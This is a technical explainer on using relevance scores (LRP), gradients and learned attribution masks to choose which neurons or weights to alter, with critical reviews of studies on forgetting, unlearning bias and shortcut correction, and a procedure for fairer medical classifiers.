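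Relevance and gradient differ most for weights close to zero. Suppose the network had a fourth neuron, h4 = ReLU(x1 + x2), with an outgoing weight of 0. The weight's relevance is zero for both groups, but its gradient is 3 for A and 4 for B. Raising the weight to 0.5 raises the output by 1.5 for A and 2 for B. Ordinary gradient descent changes each weight in proportion to its gradient, whatever the weight's size, so fine-tuning can quickly change weights that have no relevance.

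Gradient descent, however, follows the gradient of the loss, which can be zero even for parameters that would do great harm if changed. Suppose the correct outputs for the two groups are 4 and 5, the network already gives them, and the loss is half the squared error. The gradient of the loss is then zero for every parameter. Second derivatives can still distinguish the harmful changes, because they measure how steeply the loss curves upward. If one parameter θ changes by δ, the loss rises by about ½δ²(∂f/∂θ)².

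| Change to h3 | Group | Change in output | Gradient's estimate | Rise in loss | Second-derivative estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outgoing weight −1 → −2 | A | −1 | −1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Outgoing weight −1 → −2 | B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Bias 0 → 3 | A | −3 | −3 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| Bias 0 → 3 | B | −1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |

Both estimates are exact in the first three rows. In the last row they are wrong, as relevance was, because all three describe the network near its present state, where h3 is off for group B. The engineer could have foreseen the problem from the neuron's sum before the ReLU. It was −2 for group B, so raising the bias is harmless only up to an increase of 2.

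An engineer can use relevance alone to predict the effect of scaling or removing a single weight that feeds a linear output, and the gradient alone to predict the effect of a small change to any one parameter. When the network already fits the data, second derivatives help estimate how much a change would increase the loss, which is how *FairPrune* uses them.

None of these covers large changes to many parameters at once. If the engineer makes both changes to h3 together, A's output falls by 7, although it fell by only 1 and 3 when they were made separately. The higher bias makes h3 more active, and the larger outgoing weight then multiplies the extra activation. Fine-tuning can alter every parameter in a network, so many such interactions can occur.

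### Freezing the relevant neurons

One early use of relevance was to decide which neurons should not change. A network that learns a second task often loses the ability to perform the first, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting. Ede, Baghdadlian and colleagues (2022), in *Explain to Not Forget*, tried to prevent this with a method called relevance-based neural freezing. It repeats four steps for each task:

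1. Train the network on the task.
2. Score the units by LRP on a small reference set, then remove the least relevant ones until accuracy has dropped by a set amount, usually 2%.
3. Freeze the units that are left by setting their learning rate to zero.
4. Restore the removed units and let them learn the next task.

Each task has its own output layer, and the network receives the task's identity along with the input. The table gives accuracy in percent for three pairs of tasks. The age tasks use Adience, a collection of face photographs in eight age groups.

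| First task, then second task | Training | First task, before → after the second | Second task | Average at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four younger age groups, then four older | Ordinary | 64.4 → 18.7 | 58.2 | 38.4 |
| | Freezing | 62.5 → 62.9 | 50.0 | 56.5 |
| Four mixed age groups, then the other four | Ordinary | 68.3 → 52.7 | 80.4 | 66.6 |
| | Freezing | 70.9 → 70.1 | 75.9 | 73.0 |
| ImageNet, then all eight age groups | Ordinary | 71.5 → 51.5 | 51.0 | 51.3 |
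| | Freezing | 71.5 → 69.1 | 44.7 | 56.9 |

Freezing preserved nearly all the accuracy on the first task but lowered accuracy on the second by 5 to 8 points. The gains were larger over longer sequences of tasks. Average accuracy was about 35 points higher than with ordinary fine-tuning after six ImageNet tasks, and more than 40 points higher after ten CIFAR-100 tasks. But freezing lowered average accuracy from 77% to 75% on ten versions of the handwritten digits, each with its pixels shuffled differently. Fewer than 10% of the units were still free after the first two versions, and Ede and colleagues attribute the drop to the network's small capacity.

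Because step 2 measures accuracy as it removes units, the frozen units can perform the task almost as well as the whole network even if the ranking is poor. With a better ranking, step 2 can remove more units before accuracy falls to the limit, which leaves more units free to learn. In VGG-16, preserving performance on ImageNet took 73.5% of the units, which left 26.5% for the faces.

Ede and colleagues compared their method only with ordinary fine-tuning, so their experiments don't show how much of the retained accuracy came from using LRP to choose which units to freeze. Freezing three-quarters of a network would probably reduce forgetting even if the units were chosen at random. They also took the reference images from the test data and used test accuracy to decide when to stop removing units, which may have slightly inflated the results.

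Freezing the relevant neurons also leaves the problem of silent neurons unsolved. Suppose the engineer freezes h1 and h2 and lets h3 learn a new task. If training raises h3's bias to 3, B's output on the old task falls to 4, because the old output layer still receives h3's activation. The engineer could prevent this by permanently cutting the connections from free units to frozen ones and to the old output layer, so that the old task depends only on frozen parameters. Ede and colleagues restored those connections, and some forgetting remained. In a sequence of five tasks with two handwritten digits each, accuracy on the first pair ended just below 90%, about 20 points higher than without freezing.

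### Does a successful change confirm the location?

Hase and colleagues, writing about research on editing, object to inferring from experiments like this one that the method found the right neurons. They argue that a successful edit leaves open whether edits work better where the localisation is stronger, whether the edit had to be at that location, and whether another location would have been better. In their experiments with GPT-J, which used causal tracing and not LRP, edits did not work better where the localisation was stronger, though this varied between models in the later study of masked diffusion models.

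All three questions apply to relevance. To answer them for neural freezing, a researcher would freeze equal numbers of units from the top, middle and bottom of the ranking, as well as random units, and compare how well the network still performs the old task in each case. The same design would work for fine-tuning.

### Scores learned from trial changes

An alternative is to build the intervention into the scoring. Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Matryoshka Attribution*, start every component of a language model with a score of zero and improve the scores by gradient descent. At each step, they draw a random budget k, the number of components to keep, and give each component i a mask value between 0 and 1:

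maskᵢ = σ(scoreᵢ + c)

Here σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), and the method chooses c so that the mask values add up to k. With scores of 2, 0 and −2, a budget of k = 1 gives masks of about 0.71, 0.25 and 0.04, and a budget of k = 2 gives about 0.96, 0.75 and 0.29. Each component's value becomes a mixture of its normal value, weighted by the mask, and its value on a contrasting prompt. The method runs the model with these mixed values and adjusts the scores to better preserve the original answer. Because the budget keeps changing, the same scores have to work for both small and large sets of components.

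Arora and colleagues prove that after one step of plain gradient descent, the method's expected scores match a version of integrated gradients, one of the older methods, up to scaling and a constant shift. Anything the method adds beyond this must come from the later steps, when it recalculates gradients under masks that depend on its own scores.

They compared the resulting rankings with two forms of LRP. Both measures in the table keep the highest-ranked components and replace the rest with their values from the contrasting prompt. The first measures how much of the original difference between two logits remains, and the second measures how often the model still prefers the original answer. Both average over many sizes of the kept set, but the second gives much more weight to small sets. "Components" are attention heads and whole feed-forward blocks in four models, and "neurons" are feed-forward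 neurons in Llama 3.1 8B, with scores averaged over eight tasks.

| Ranking | Components: logit difference | Components: answers | Neurons: logit difference | Neurons: answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution patching | 0.46 | 0.15 | 1.49 | 0.48 |
| RelP | 0.72 | 0.26 | – | – |
| AttnLRP | 1.32 | 0.43 | 1.63 | 0.54 |
| Integrated gradients, 10 steps | 1.30 | 0.47 | 1.47 | 0.60 |
| Matryoshka attribution | 2.06 | 0.48 | 6.22 | 0.56 |

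The learned scores are far ahead on the logit difference, but Arora and colleagues trained them to maximise that quantity. It also has no upper limit. A set of neurons scores above 1 if it makes the model favour the original answer more strongly than the whole network does, which can happen when the discarded neurons were holding that answer back. The lead is small when the test counts answers. For single neurons, integrated gradients did better than the learned scores in their standard form, and AttnLRP was close behind. (Drawing small budgets more often made the learned scores slightly better than integrated gradients on this test.)

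The scores also depend heavily on the version of LRP. RelP and AttnLRP use similar rules except in the attention layers, where RelP treats the attention weights as constants, but AttnLRP scored almost twice as high on components. RelP had agreed well with activation patching in experiments by Jafari and colleagues, but patching one component at a time may be the wrong standard. When Arora and colleagues ranked components by their actual individual effects, the better of two versions of this ranking did slightly worse than AttnLRP on the logit difference. Their test replaces many components together, and individual effects don't add up to the effect of a joint change.

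AttnLRP was also more competitive when the researchers set the discarded components to zero. It then did much better than expected gradients, a relative of integrated gradients, though the two had roughly matched on the logit difference for components. This fits the earlier proofs, in which relevance predicts the effect of setting an activation to zero.

The same learning procedure can score parameters. It then needs two versions of a network, such as one from before fine-tuning and one from after, and the mask decides how much of each weight's change to keep:

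weight = old weight + mask × (new weight − old weight)

Arora and colleagues used this to find a small share of a chat model's weights that largely determined whether it refused requests. Reverting those weights harmed the model's other abilities less than reverting an equal share chosen by expected gradients. The researchers did not test LRP on weights.

This method comes closer than any relevance score to answering an engineer's question about parameters, because its scores come from changing the parameters and observing the output. It requires a second version of the network, which an engineer with an unfair skin classifier could create by fine-tuning the whole network on a balanced set of patients. The engineer could then learn which parts of that change help the worst-served group without harming the others. The experiments don't test this with demographic groups.

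### Where the errors go

A change aimed at one group can affect others, and some ways of summarising the damage hide what happened. Haruna, Dauda and colleagues (2026), in *Bias Redistribution in Visual Machine Unlearning*, studied this with CLIP, a model that represents images and texts as lists of numbers, called embeddings, in a shared space. They used CLIP to sort the celebrity photographs in CelebA into young women, young men, old women and old men by matching each one to the closest of four text descriptions. Then they tried to make the classifier forget young women.

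They did this in three ways. The first erased the embedding of the text "a photo of a young woman", and the second spread that embedding over the other three texts. The third removed from every embedding the direction from the average image of the other groups to the average image of a young woman. None of these methods selects neurons or uses LRP. The table gives the change in accuracy, in percentage points, for the smallest CLIP model tested.

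| Method | Young women | Young men | Old women | Old men | Redistribution score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erase the text | −98.8 | +0.9 | +71.2 | 0.0 | 24.0 |
| Spread the text over the others | −98.8 | −14.1 | +70.0 | +28.8 | 37.6 |
| Remove the direction | −34.5 | −29.9 | +0.1 | −34.5 | 21.5 |

When the text for "young woman" was removed, photographs of young women were usually classified as "old woman" rather than "young man". This is expected from the embeddings, because the cosine similarity is 0.945 between young and old women but 0.885 between young women and young men. Haruna and colleagues conclude that forgetting a group shifts bias along gender lines.

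The large positive numbers, however, are improvements, because they measure accuracy on photographs of old women. Going by the published figures, the original classifier recognised only about 26% of old women, presumably because it labelled most of the others young. Once it could no longer answer "young woman", it recognised 97%. The change harmed young women, whom the classifier now labelled old.

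The redistribution score is the average size of the changes in the three groups that the classifier should remember, ignoring their signs. Erasing the text scores 24.0, and average accuracy over those three groups rose by the same amount. Removing the direction has the best score, 21.5, but it is the only method that lowered their average accuracy, and it reduced accuracy for old men as much as for the young women it targeted. The BiasScore of Martra and colleagues has a similar problem because it also ignores signs.

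An engineer who alters high-relevance neurons should therefore record whether each group's accuracy rises or falls and which wrong labels the affected patients receive. If a classifier stops recognising melanoma in one group, calling the lesions another kind of skin cancer is much less dangerous than calling them harmless, but accuracy is the same in both cases. Similarly, in the class unlearning experiments of Chang and colleagues, accuracy on the forgotten class doesn't show which labels its images received instead.

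### Using LRP to find the groups

Measuring every group requires knowing who belongs to which, and LRP can sometimes help when nobody has recorded this. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, compared five ways of correcting image classifiers that rely on a shortcut, meaning a feature that accompanies the right label in the training data but isn't a valid reason for it. One of their data sets contains tissue images from two hospitals, which differ in colour depending on the hospital. In one version, 98% of the cancer images came from one hospital and 98% of the healthy images from the other. The classifier was right on 99% of validation images with the same imbalance. Its accuracy was 55% on a balanced test set, and 9% on the worst of the four combinations of hospital and diagnosis.

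Most of the correction methods need to know which images contain the shortcut. When no such labels exist, SpRAy can propose them. It uses LRP or a variant to compute relevance scores for every image, at either the pixels or an internal layer, and then groups images with similar scores. A person inspects the groups and decides which reflect the shortcut. SpRAy uses relevance to sort images, not to choose neurons or weights.

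SpRAy worked well when the shortcut was background brightness in simple artificial images. But Delzer and Bender couldn't obtain usable labels in four of the nine settings, including a blond hair classifier whose shortcut was the person's sex. Among the labels they did use, accuracy for small groups was as low as 20%. Some of the usable groupings also took extensive tuning by researchers who already knew the shortcut.

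They tested these correction methods:

- DFR retrains the last layer on equal numbers of images from each group.
- Group DRO retrains all layers and gives more weight to groups with a high loss.
- P-ClArC removes the direction associated with the shortcut from one layer's activations.
- RR-ClArC fine-tunes the network with a penalty for sensitivity to that direction.
- CFKD alters images until the classifier's prediction changes, asks an expert whether the correct label has changed as well, and retrains on the images where it hasn't.

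The table gives worst-group accuracy as a percentage for two medical data sets. In this version of the tissue data set, half of the healthy images came from each hospital. The follicle classifier had to judge the maturity of ovarian follicles, and it used their size as a shortcut.

| Method | Tissue, true labels | Tissue, SpRAy labels | Follicles, true labels | Follicles, SpRAy labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
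| No correction | 42.1 | 42.1 | 48.1 | 48.1 |
| DFR | 60.5 | 57.5 | 70.8 | 66.7 |
| Group DRO | 75.6 | 38.6 | 66.7 | 59.3 |
| P-ClArC | 65.3 | 32.2 | 66.7 | 66.7 |
| RR-ClArC | 54.9 | 34.7 | 66.7 | 45.8 |
| CFKD (needs no group labels) | 36.2 | 36.2 | 66.7 | 66.7 |

With SpRAy's labels, three of the four methods that use labels gave lower accuracy on the worst tissue group than no correction did. Average accuracy over the four groups rose slightly with all three, so an engineer who checked only the average would have accepted the change. The follicle results are less certain because at most 24 images of the rarest group were left after training, so a single image shifts that group's accuracy by at least four points.

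CFKD had the highest average group accuracy in six of the nine settings, even when the other methods had the true labels. But CFKD had help from an expert, a role Delzer and Bender gave to a classifier trained on balanced data. Bender had also helped to develop CFKD. In the tissue data, CFKD lowered worst-group accuracy.

Delzer and Bender chose which layer to alter for P-ClArC and RR-ClArC by trying several and keeping the one with the best results on the validation images. Except in the follicle data, each small group had only two validation images, so its accuracy could only be 0%, 50% or 100%. They themselves call the selection unreliable.

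### A procedure for choosing parameters

Relevance can still narrow the search, provided that trial changes decide the outcome. An engineer who wants to repair the skin classifier could proceed as follows:

1. Divide the patients who were not in the training data into three sets, with every skin-tone group and diagnosis in each. Use the first to compute scores, the second to compare trial changes, and the third only once, at the end.
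2. Rank the neurons by relevance contrast within each diagnosis, explaining the difference between two logits. Rank them by the gradient of the loss as well, since a weight with no relevance can still have a large gradient. In a ReLU network, also list the neurons that are off for a group but close to switching on.
3. Make the change that is actually planned, starting from a fresh copy of the network each time. If the plan is to fine-tune 500 neurons, fine-tune the 500 that each ranking selects. Then do the same with several random sets that have as many neurons in each layer, and with the last layer alone.
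4. For each copy, count the errors in every combination of group and diagnosis, and record which wrong labels the patients receive.
5. Choose the change that helps the worst-served group without unacceptable harm to another, and confirm the result on the third set.

If the random sets do as well in step 3 as the relevance ranking, the engineer can still use the best repair but has no reason to credit the ranking for it.

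In steps 4 and 5, the engineer should compare the same patients before and after the change, since only those whose diagnosis switches between right and wrong affect the result. Suppose the change corrects eight diagnoses in a group of 50 and introduces two new errors. Accuracy rises by 12 points, but if corrections and new errors were equally likely, a split at least this uneven would occur about 11% of the time. With 16 corrections and 4 new errors among 100 patients, accuracy rises by the same amount, but a split at least that uneven would occur only about 1% of the time.
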